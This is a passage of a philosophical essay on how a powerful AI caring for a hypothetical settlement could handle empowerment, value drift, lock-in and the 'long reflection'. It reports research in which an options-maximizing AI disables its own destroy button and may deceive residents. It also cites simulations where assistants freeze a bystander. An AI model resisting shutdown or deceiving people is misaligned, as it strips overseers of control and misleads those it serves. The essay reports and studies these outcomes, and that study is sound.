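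Somebody still has to choose the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms, one of which makes the AI treat all the goals in the set alike. If the set includes the goal of poisoning a neighbour, it counts as much as the goal of visiting one. They list the choice of goals among the parts of the design that could go wrong.

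### One person's options and another's

People's options also depend on one another. The widower can visit his daughter on Sunday only if she stays at home, so it isn't clear whether the visit is his option or partly hers.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an AI helps somebody else. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They tried 100 layouts for each level of ability. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of them:

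| What the assistant could do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would never help the user. The assistants that inferred a goal often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way.

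An AI that serves specific wishes may therefore harm other people more than one that tries to keep the user's options open, at least when the AI is powerful. That is a point in favour of process-based kindness, although even the AI with the better objective harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts. The grid is very simple, and the researchers measured empowerment only three steps ahead, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real settlement.

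The settlement's AI cares about everyone, so it could add up their empowerment. When Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the bystander equally, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where it had previously lost and showed no significant change in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. They point out that no fact determines whom to favour, so the AI has to choose the weights.

Heitzig and Potham choose weights that protect people who have little power. Each person contributes −2^(−W) to the total, where W is their power in bits, so extra power adds less to the total the more a person already has. Suppose the widower and his neighbour have 1 bit each. Their total is −½ − ½, or −1. If the AI takes away his last choice, he alone contributes −1, and her contribution stays below zero however much power the AI gives her. The total would fall below −1, so the AI leaves him his choice.

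This protection weakens as the group grows. If the widower has two neighbours with 1 bit each, the total starts at −1.5. The AI could take away his last choice and still improve the total by giving both neighbours more than 2 bits each, which is the power to choose between more than four certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham let the strength of the protection vary by replacing −2^(−W) with −2^(−ξW). They prove that gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Protecting the widower against gains to all 999 of his neighbours would require ξ to be almost 10, but it is 1 in the version above. The AI decides how many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss when it chooses ξ.

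They also expect that such an AI might sometimes mislead people about each other. If the residents would save water only if they thought everyone else was saving it, the AI could leave them all with more options by telling them that everyone else was, even if it wasn't true. They suggest penalizing such false beliefs, which means valuing something besides power.

### Money that arrives in different ways

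People may use the same amount of money differently depending on how it arrives. In 2016, the economists Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro reported on a trial in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households money with no conditions. The researchers randomly varied whether the money came all at once or in monthly payments over nine months. Monthly payments improved food security more, while households that got a lump sum were more likely to buy durable goods.

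A larger trial with the same charity covered 295 Kenyan villages. In 44, every adult was to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years. In 80, adults received the same daily amount for two years, and in 71 they received a lump sum of about $500, roughly the value of the two years of payments. The other 100 villages received nothing. In 2023 Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues compared the results after about two years, when all the paid groups had received similar amounts. The lump sums and the 12-year payments had helped local businesses noticeably more than the two-year payments had.

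The difference between the 12-year and two-year villages is especially relevant to the settlement, because people in both had received the same payments so far but expected different payments later. Many people in the 12-year villages joined savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot, so they could turn small payments into a large one.

So to give each resident an energy budget, the settlement's AI has to decide whether to supply a year's energy in January or a little every morning, and how long to promise that the supply will last. People may cook better dinners if the energy comes daily, and more of them may build kilns if it comes yearly. The AI can reduce this influence by letting residents save, borrow and choose their own schedules, as the savings clubs did. But it can't avoid the question of how long the supply will last, because people will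 plan on some assumption even if the AI says nothing.

These trials measured spending, food and business, not what people came to value. Someone who runs a pottery for ten years will probably meet different people and think about different things than someone who cooks for friends, but the trials don't show whether the two would come to disagree about the contentment drug.

### What protection takes away

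Protecting people from rivals also lets them keep their influence despite their mistakes, so safety may be no more neutral than money, even though a person needs to be alive to want anything. Christiano, who wants to keep competition out of deliberation, illustrates this with three people who would normally lose influence. Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it. Bob's community reasons badly, keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. Charlie is careless and, given enough time, will build a dangerous AI or go mad. Under perfect protection, each of them keeps a full share of the future and may spend it on something that nobody really likes.

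Suppose Bob's community in the settlement decides that crops grow better if nobody waters them. Outside the settlement, its members would be hungry by autumn and might reconsider. Inside, the AI feeds them, so they can keep believing it for decades and teach it to their children. The AI could let a failed harvest leave them with less food without letting anyone starve, but then it has to decide how unpleasant a mistake should be. A winter of smaller meals might change their minds, or it might convince them that the AI had sabotaged the harvest.

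Competition corrects only some kinds of mistake. People who are wrong about irrigation lose out, but a community that neglects its old people might outcompete one that looks after them. Christiano doesn't think competition is a reliable safeguard or the best possible one. He thinks careful people would look for choices that would make them lose to others in the outside world, and ask whether they still stand by them. He also sees some promise in milder rivalry, such as countries trying to be good places to live, and in temporary restrictions that end once people have shown enough competence.

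The residents could set up something similar by forming several villages and letting people move between them. The AI would then have made the villages compete for popularity instead of food. Bob's village would lose members if its ideas made life there miserable. But a village that expected everyone to spend their evenings nursing the sick might also lose members, even if its ideas were good.

Protection also benefits some people at others' expense, and Christiano expects this of any way of separating deliberation from competition. If the AI stops people from buying advertisements or shouting each other down, it disadvantages rich people and those whose views gain the most from being shouted. Disadvantaging them may be a good reason to do it, but that depends on a view about which kinds of persuasion deserve to succeed.

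### Limits on dangerous wishes

An AI that keeps people safe has to refuse some of their requests. It can easily justify refusing to help someone poison a town's well, but a refusal is harder to justify when the request endangers only the person making it.

Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI using their measure would give someone the means of self-harm only if it believed the person most probably wouldn't use them that way. They expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others. These are hypotheses that they haven't formally proved. In the settlement, the AI might give a rope to a neighbour who likes climbing and refuse one to the widower. The refusal could save his life. But he might want the rope for his boat, and without it he can't easily show that the AI's forecast is wrong.

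The AI could avoid singling him out by following a general rule, such as refusing to help with anything that carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing the person who asks. If all 1,000 residents took risks at that limit, about one of them would die each year. Climbing the highest mountains is much more dangerous than that, so the AI would refuse to help climbers who know the risk and think it worth taking. A limit of 1 in 50 would allow it to help them, but it might also end up helping others take chances they hadn't understood. The AI can't calculate how many deaths a year to accept for the sake of mountaineering.

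A rule about death also covers no other loss, so it would allow the contentment drug, which kills nobody. To restrict the drug on grounds of safety, the AI has to treat the permanent loss of discontent as an injury, which the people who want the drug would dispute.

The residents could set these limits themselves, but the AI needs some until they vote. Strict limits may deprive people of things they want for a few months, but under loose ones, some people who would have voted for stricter limits may die before the vote. This favours starting with strict limits and relaxing them later, at least where the harm would be irreversible.

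### Respecting boundaries

The AI might instead let people do as they like within a space of their own. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of friendly, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but by ordinary liberal standards it is nobody else's business, just as stamp collecting isn't. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do within their own space "meddling preferences". He thinks a nice person should probably also leave peaceful aliens mostly alone if they made nothing but paperclips and didn't suffer.

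This gives the AI a fairly definite answer about the drug. A man's moods are his own if anything is, so the AI shouldn't stop him from changing them, and his daughter's wish that he keep minding when she is unhappy looks like a meddling preference. She would probably reply that a father's concern for his child is partly the child's business. Drawing the boundary around him alone settles the dispute in his favour, when a boundary around the family would give her a say.

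Carlsmith doesn't claim that respecting boundaries makes anyone neutral. Respecting them doesn't mean letting parents abuse their children at home, and he thinks it shouldn't mean letting people torture digital minds on their own computers. It also requires some account of when something comes to belong to someone. In the settlement, that account starts with the AI's choice of the valley and its borders.

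Respecting the widower's boundaries doesn't require the AI to make the drug for him either. Leaving him alone could mean neither stopping him nor helping him, in which case he stays as he is unless he can make the drug himself. Carlsmith's kind of niceness goes further and includes helping people on their own terms when the help is easy for the AI to give. An AI that is nice in this way must decide which requests to meet, so it can't stay out of people's lives.

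### What an AI leaves behind when it withdraws

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer shows how much harm can follow from restraint when the helper understands much more than those it helps. In one scenario, humans who serve ants do only what the ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so when an epidemic comes, the colonies collapse and the humans don't know why. In another, the humans understand the epidemic but may help only by passing on information. They can't explain infection to an ant, so the ants die anyway.

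Other humans may do anything except change the ants' surroundings. They guard the colonies against new diseases, start work on the threats from meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth as the Sun ages. The ants survive, but they can never live on another planet, because that would mean altering the ant hill. Conitzer thinks they might have liked to if they could have understood the offer.

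Conitzer's examples show that respecting a way of life can mean letting it end or keeping it fixed. None of the humans in them simply abandons the ants, though, and his subject is how to instruct a superintelligence, not whether it should withdraw. The settlement's residents are better off than the ants because they can understand infection and could agree in advance to protection from dangers they don't understand. The AI would then have permission to act, but it would still decide what counted as a danger.

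Leaving people alone also needs a baseline. The AI might try to give the residents the lives they would have had if it had never existed, but it has already taken over the world outside and can only guess what those lives would have been. It might leave and take its machines with it, which would end the energy supply and medical care. Or it might keep the machines running and refuse every new request. All of these could count as non-interference, but the choice among them could determine whether a resident with a failing heart survives.

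This problem grows with the number of things the AI could do. *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes three ways to measure negative freedom, which is freedom from limits that others impose: the number of options a person may take, the number that others rule out, and the share of possible options that remain open. Suppose that before the AI arrived, 100 things were technically possible for a resident and other people prevented 10 of them. The AI's technology makes 10,000 things possible, but the AI allows only 1,000. By the first measure, the resident is much freer, with 1,000 permitted options instead of 90. By the other two, the resident is less free, because the number of forbidden options has risen from 10 to 9,000 and the share that is open has fallen from 90% to 10%. So if the AI's refusals count as limits, it can make people less free by these two measures just by being able to do more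 than it agrees to do.

Some residents may not want the AI's help. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. For most of the values they consider, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently take away the power people gain from its help. An AI that tries to maximize people's options would therefore usually prevent them from permanently getting rid of it.

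An AI that cared about leaving people alone as well as giving them options might agree to leave. But if 600 residents ask it to leave and 400 want to keep the clinic, it can't satisfy both groups throughout the valley. It could divide the valley and withdraw from one side, but it would first have to decide which side gets the river.

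## When is reflection finished, and who decides?

If the AI stays in the valley, it will eventually have to act on a decision that the residents may change next spring. Gloor thinks this difficulty comes from reflection itself, because even open-minded people must at some point start protecting some opinions from further revision if they are to reach a result. Gloor also thinks there are probably no truths about value to find, and so no correct time to do this. If there were such truths, the correct time would be when people knew enough to see them. Even someone who keeps waiting has formed the conviction that the procedure deserves more trust than their present judgement.

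Carlsmith finds that any limit on reflection looks arbitrary. Suppose what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years. Suppose also that before a copy takes any step in its reasoning, ten more copies must consider that step for a thousand years and approve it. Carlsmith wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. He compares setting a limit to a game of naming the largest number.

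He is criticizing procedures whose result defines what is valuable. The widower only has to make a decision, and he goes on grieving while he thinks, so at some point he has a reason to stop. Suppose the first year of reflection has a 32% chance of saving him from a wrong decision about the drug, and the chance halves every year after that. If he thinks a wrong decision would be as bad as ten years of grief, another year of grief is worth enduring as long as the chance is above 10%, so he waits two years. If he thinks it would be as bad as forty years of grief, he waits four. This explains why two days would be too short and fifty years too long. But how long he should wait depends on how bad he thinks a mistake would be, which is part of what he is trying to work out.

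### Five ways to stop

Suppose the AI won't offer anyone the permanent drug until the residents have finished discussing whether it should. Every January it asks them, and the share in favour changes like this:

| Year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 62% | 54% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 53% | 58% |

The AI offers the drug if the deadline is in year 5 but refuses if it is in year 10. Nobody can move a deadline by arguing, so it is fairly impartial if people fix it before they know whom it will help. But the AI may be able to predict the polls, and so may already know whom it will help. A deadline also favours whoever is ahead on the day, and therefore people who are good at last-minute campaigns. It fails if somebody discovers, soon after it passes, something that everyone needed to know before it.

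The AI could instead give the residents a million hours of the assistant's time and act on their views when the hours run out. If that happens in year 20, they get the drug. A budget favours people who already have firm opinions, because defending an opinion usually takes fewer hours than forming one. It also gives the side that is ahead a reason to waste the remaining hours. In year 5, supporters of the drug could end the discussion early by having the assistant read them novels.

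The AI could instead stop when people's views stop changing, but views that have been stable for a while may still change later. Carlsmith allows that reflection might converge if people kept at it long enough, and there would then be little point in continuing. In the table, the result is the same three years in a row, so the AI ends the discussion in year 12 and refuses to offer the drug, although most residents would have wanted it eight years later. The total can also stay at 46% while a hundred people switch in each direction. The AI could follow individuals and check whether new arguments still move them, but people may stop responding because they are bored or have stopped listening. This rule also favours stubborn people, and if the AI applied it to the widower alone, his views would settle permanently on the day he took the drug.

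The residents could decide for themselves when they have finished. That seems the most respectful rule, but the people keenest to finish will usually be those who like the current answer. If a simple majority can end the discussion, the 62% will end it in year 1. If ending it takes everyone's agreement, a single resident can keep it open for life, and anyone who opposes the drug has a reason to do so.

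If the discussion never ends, the residents keep what they started with, which here means no permanent drug, even in the years when most of them want it. This favours people who like things as they are and fails anyone who has little time left, such as an eighty-year-old who has wanted the drug since the first poll.

### A long way in small steps

Waiting for views to settle has another weakness, which is that views can move a long way without ever moving fast. In a delegation chain, each person chooses who decides next, and people tend to choose someone like themselves. Let w be the weight a decider gives to some value, such as minding when other people are unhappy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each decider accepts a successor only if their weights differ by at most 0.02. After n steps, the total change can be as large as

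|wₙ − w₀| = 0.02 × n

If the first decider's weight is 0.90, the weight can fall to 0.10 along the chain in 40 steps of 0.02. The first decider would have refused a successor at 0.10, but nobody in the chain had to consider a successor that different from themselves. With a new decider every day, the fall takes less than six weeks. An AI that treated the weight as settled when it changed by only 0.02 would have declared reflection finished at any point during the fall.

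Steps in random directions would mostly cancel out. Forty of them would typically change the weight by about 0.02 × √40, or 0.13, and a change of 0.80 would take around 1,600. So if a weight falls from 0.90 to 0.10 in 40 steps, something has almost certainly pushed it the same way each time. The cause could be a good argument that people are slowly absorbing, or an assistant that is always slightly too cheerful. Asking the last decider which it was won't help much, because self-ratification is easy for someone who now has a weight of 0.10.

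The AI could give the first decider a veto over every later one whose weight differs from 0.90 by more than 0.10. The weight could then fall in five steps to 0.80, but no lower. This would stop both the cheerful assistant and the good argument, because the veto depends only on how far someone has moved from the original view. For example, a man in 1800 who gave a weight of 0.90 to wives obeying their husbands would have vetoed most of his descendants.

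The veto prevents drift only by giving present views authority over later ones. Letting the first decider hear the reasons for a change before using the veto doesn't avoid this. If she is persuaded, she has become one of the later deciders, and if she isn't, she still blocks the change based on her old view. Spreading the veto among more people only slows the drift. Suppose every decider can reject anyone up to ten steps later whose weight differs from their own by more than 0.10. The weight can still fall to 0.10, though it now takes 75 steps.

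In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes almost the same device as a way to make a regime permanent. He imagines a dominant power that trains an AI to enforce its constitution, stores copies, and reloads the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI-based institutions could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A veto that lets the residents protect their sympathy for one another could equally let a dictator protect his rule.

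A weaker safeguard is to let the first decider object but not decide. An objection might double the next waiting period and oblige the later decider to answer it. The AI could also start 20 chains from the same person, with different books and different company. If the chains ended up far apart, she would know that where her own chain ended depended a lot on chance. If they all fell to 0.10, there might be a good reason, or the same assistant might have influenced them all.

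### The long reflection

Some philosophers want humanity to pause and reflect before it does anything it can't undo. Toby Ord set out a strategy for this in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach existential security, a place where existential risk "is low and stays low", in Ord's words as quoted in *What is existential security*. People would then work out what the best kind of future would be, during a period called the Long Reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve it.

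Supporters have proposed very different lengths for the period of reflection. Ord wrote of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill spoke of perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview. Any of these would be safe only if the yearly risk of catastrophe were extremely low. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe during a 10,000-year reflection would be about 63%.

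Even if humanity were safe for that long, someone would have to stop people from acting before the reflection was over. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to a change that is extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics, and Hanson thinks such coordination could fairly be called world government. He also objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values.

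Hanson also expects that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. This is the settlement's unanimity rule on a much larger scale, and it suggests how a measure meant to keep future options open could end up preventing people from choosing them.

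MacAskill's own safeguards can conflict. In his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, he suggested fairly free migration, because where people choose to live is evidence about which societies are better. But he also wanted to stop any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by capping each country's population. In the settlement, a village that everyone wanted to join would reach its limit and have to turn people away, so migration would no longer show how strongly people preferred it.

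Hanson's objections remain a problem for anyone who wants a worldwide pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions how to carry out a long reflection and how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism. The settlement has it easier in one respect, because the AI already has the power to enforce a pause and nobody has to build a world government. But the residents can't take that power back if the AI uses it badly.

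MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would look like. His provisional list of what viatopia might need includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, helping better arguments win over time, and making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This leaves Hanson's worry partly unanswered, because something has to provide that stability and might provide too much of it.

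In an interview published in April 2026, MacAskill compared his approach to the US Constitutional Convention. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, summarizes the aim as locking in a way of deliberating that allows experiments, while leaving the outcome open. *Why Viatopia is Important* describes MacAskill's related idea of bootstrapping, in which a global convention keeps extending its own deadline as it finds more to consider.

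An extendable deadline is better for people who discover something after a fixed one would have passed, but it also gives whoever runs the convention a reason to keep finding more to consider. MacAskill himself describes this danger, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Leaders who are secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40. After five such terms they would have been in charge for 310 years, although nobody ever granted them more than the next term.

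MacAskill's remedy in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* is to make commitments explicitly temporary, so that major laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution naturally expired after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in Intelsat.

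Expiry still favors one side, however, because something has to happen when people can't agree on a new rule. If the settlement's waiting period expires and the residents can't agree on another, there is no wait, which suits the people who never wanted one. Keeping the old rule until they agreed would suit its supporters.

### Whether protected communities get stuck

Endless reflection is worth having only if people who go wrong eventually notice. Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, disagreed about this in the comments on Christiano's proposal to separate deliberation from competition. Christiano had admitted that a world where you can only wait for people to snap out of their mistakes is a bit scary.

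Dai suspected that human deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and they spread because its heirs conquered other people, or because others adopted them to avoid conquest or keep up. Without that pressure, Dai thought, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, because people choose beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. New technology can also disrupt good habits without anyone intending it, as Dai thought cable news and social media had.

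Christiano replied that there wasn't much evidence for widespread, permanent backsliding. He said that violence and insecure property seemed to have played an essential part in many cases where societies had badly regressed, and that his proposal would remove both. Dai conceded that direct evidence of permanent backsliding is hard to find because nobody can see far enough ahead, but thought the recent decline in public argument was severe. Dai also asked why Christiano was so sure that nearly everyone would eventually abandon bad ideas.

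Dai thought humanity would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value to failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed it would lose about 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the losses from the avoidable mistakes but would do little about most of the harder ones.

Such different estimates could come from different assumptions about how often sound communities go wrong. Suppose that in every generation, a mistaken community has a 10% chance of recovering. If a sound community has a 2.5% chance of going wrong, about 20% of communities will be mistaken at any time in the long run. If that chance is 10%, half will be. Nobody has measured either rate for communities that are safe, rich and free of rivals, so both estimates are little more than informed guesses.

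The model also assumes that recovery stays possible. If 20% of communities are mistaken, and in each generation 1% of those bind their descendants to the mistake, then roughly half of all communities are stuck for good after about 350 generations. Christiano thinks this ability to lock in a poor view is the main source of avoidable losses, so he would consider paternalistic restrictions on some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible. In the settlement, Bob's community could go on believing that crops grow better without water, but the AI would refuse to make its children incapable of doubting it. This rule is easier to defend than one about what Bob should believe, and it is useful whether Dai or Christiano is right about how often people recover.

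### Keeping choices open

Never declaring reflection finished works better if the AI doesn't make people wait for everything. It can act on provisional answers when it can undo the results, and refuse or delay only actions it can't undo. For the widower, it might make a version of the drug that wears off after a year. His grief would then return for two weeks, and the AI would ask whether he wanted another year of contentment.

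This is probably the best answer to his request. He gets relief tonight, he doesn't have to predict how he will feel in forty years, and his daughter has a chance every year to talk to a father who minds when she is unhappy. If the AI has misjudged him, he will have lost about a year. But during the contented months he may well ask it to skip the two weeks, since he can see nothing wrong with his life. If the AI refuses, it is putting the wishes he had while grieving above the ones he has now. If it agrees each year, the effect is the same as giving him the permanent drug.

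Some people also want a thing partly because it is permanent. The neighbour who never wants to become someone who is content regardless of what happens to her can avoid the drug every year, but a rule that keeps every choice open denies her the security of knowing that she will never take it, for the sake of a later self who may want something else. People can still make promises to each other, and most promises work without altering anyone's brain, but she would be right to say that the AI has put her ability to change her mind above what she wants.

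Hanson's point about small changes also applies here. If 700 residents renew the yearly drug for thirty years, they can each still stop when the yearly two weeks arrive. But by then there may be hardly anyone who knows how to sit with a bereaved neighbour, and the first person to stop would grieve among people who find grief puzzling. The AI might have to limit how many people take the drug at once so that stopping remains a real option, and it would then be refusing a reversible request for the sake of the settlement as a whole.

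Waiting wastes few resources. Christiano guessed that delaying space colonization loses about a billionth of its value per year, so a thousand-year delay would lose about a millionth. In the settlement, the AI can pursue its own plans without delay and only has to reserve the humans' small share until they know what they want to do with it. The residents lose the most by waiting, because they spend those years without whatever the AI is holding back.

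The AI also has to judge which decisions are reversible. Choosing a library clearly is. Scanning people's brains is less clear-cut, because the AI could keep the bodies alive for a few decades in case anyone regrets the decision, if it is willing to spend the resources. So the AI still sets a stopping rule for each decision, based on how hard the result would be to undo. People who dislike that standard will usually still be able to argue with it.

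Delaying some decisions has irreversible effects. A resident with a failing heart can't put off surgery until the discussion is over. Someone whose depression could kill her this winter may need the AI to alter her mind before she has finished thinking about whether it should. The AI can give her a treatment that wears off, but it can't wait for a settled view. If the widower is seventy, ten years of reflection may take up most of the life he has left.

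Having children is the hardest case. A couple who are both 41 can't wait ten years for the residents to agree on how many people the valley should hold. The AI could freeze their eggs and sperm to keep their choice open, but they would be older parents and their child might never know its grandparents. If they have a child now, nobody can reverse that decision, and the child will one day vote on the library and the waiting period. The AI also has to decide immediately how far parents may shape a child's mind. MacAskill suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without too much pressure to share their elders' views, and that technology for designing their preferences could end it.

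Curing ageing is the obvious way to give everybody more time, but MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long any group's values stay in power. If nobody in the settlement dies or has children, the 1,000 founders keep every vote for good. If nobody dies but 20 children are born each year and vote from the age of 18, the founders lose their majority after 68 years. The AI has to decide whether to help the 41-year-old couple have a child while the residents are still discussing which outcome they prefer.
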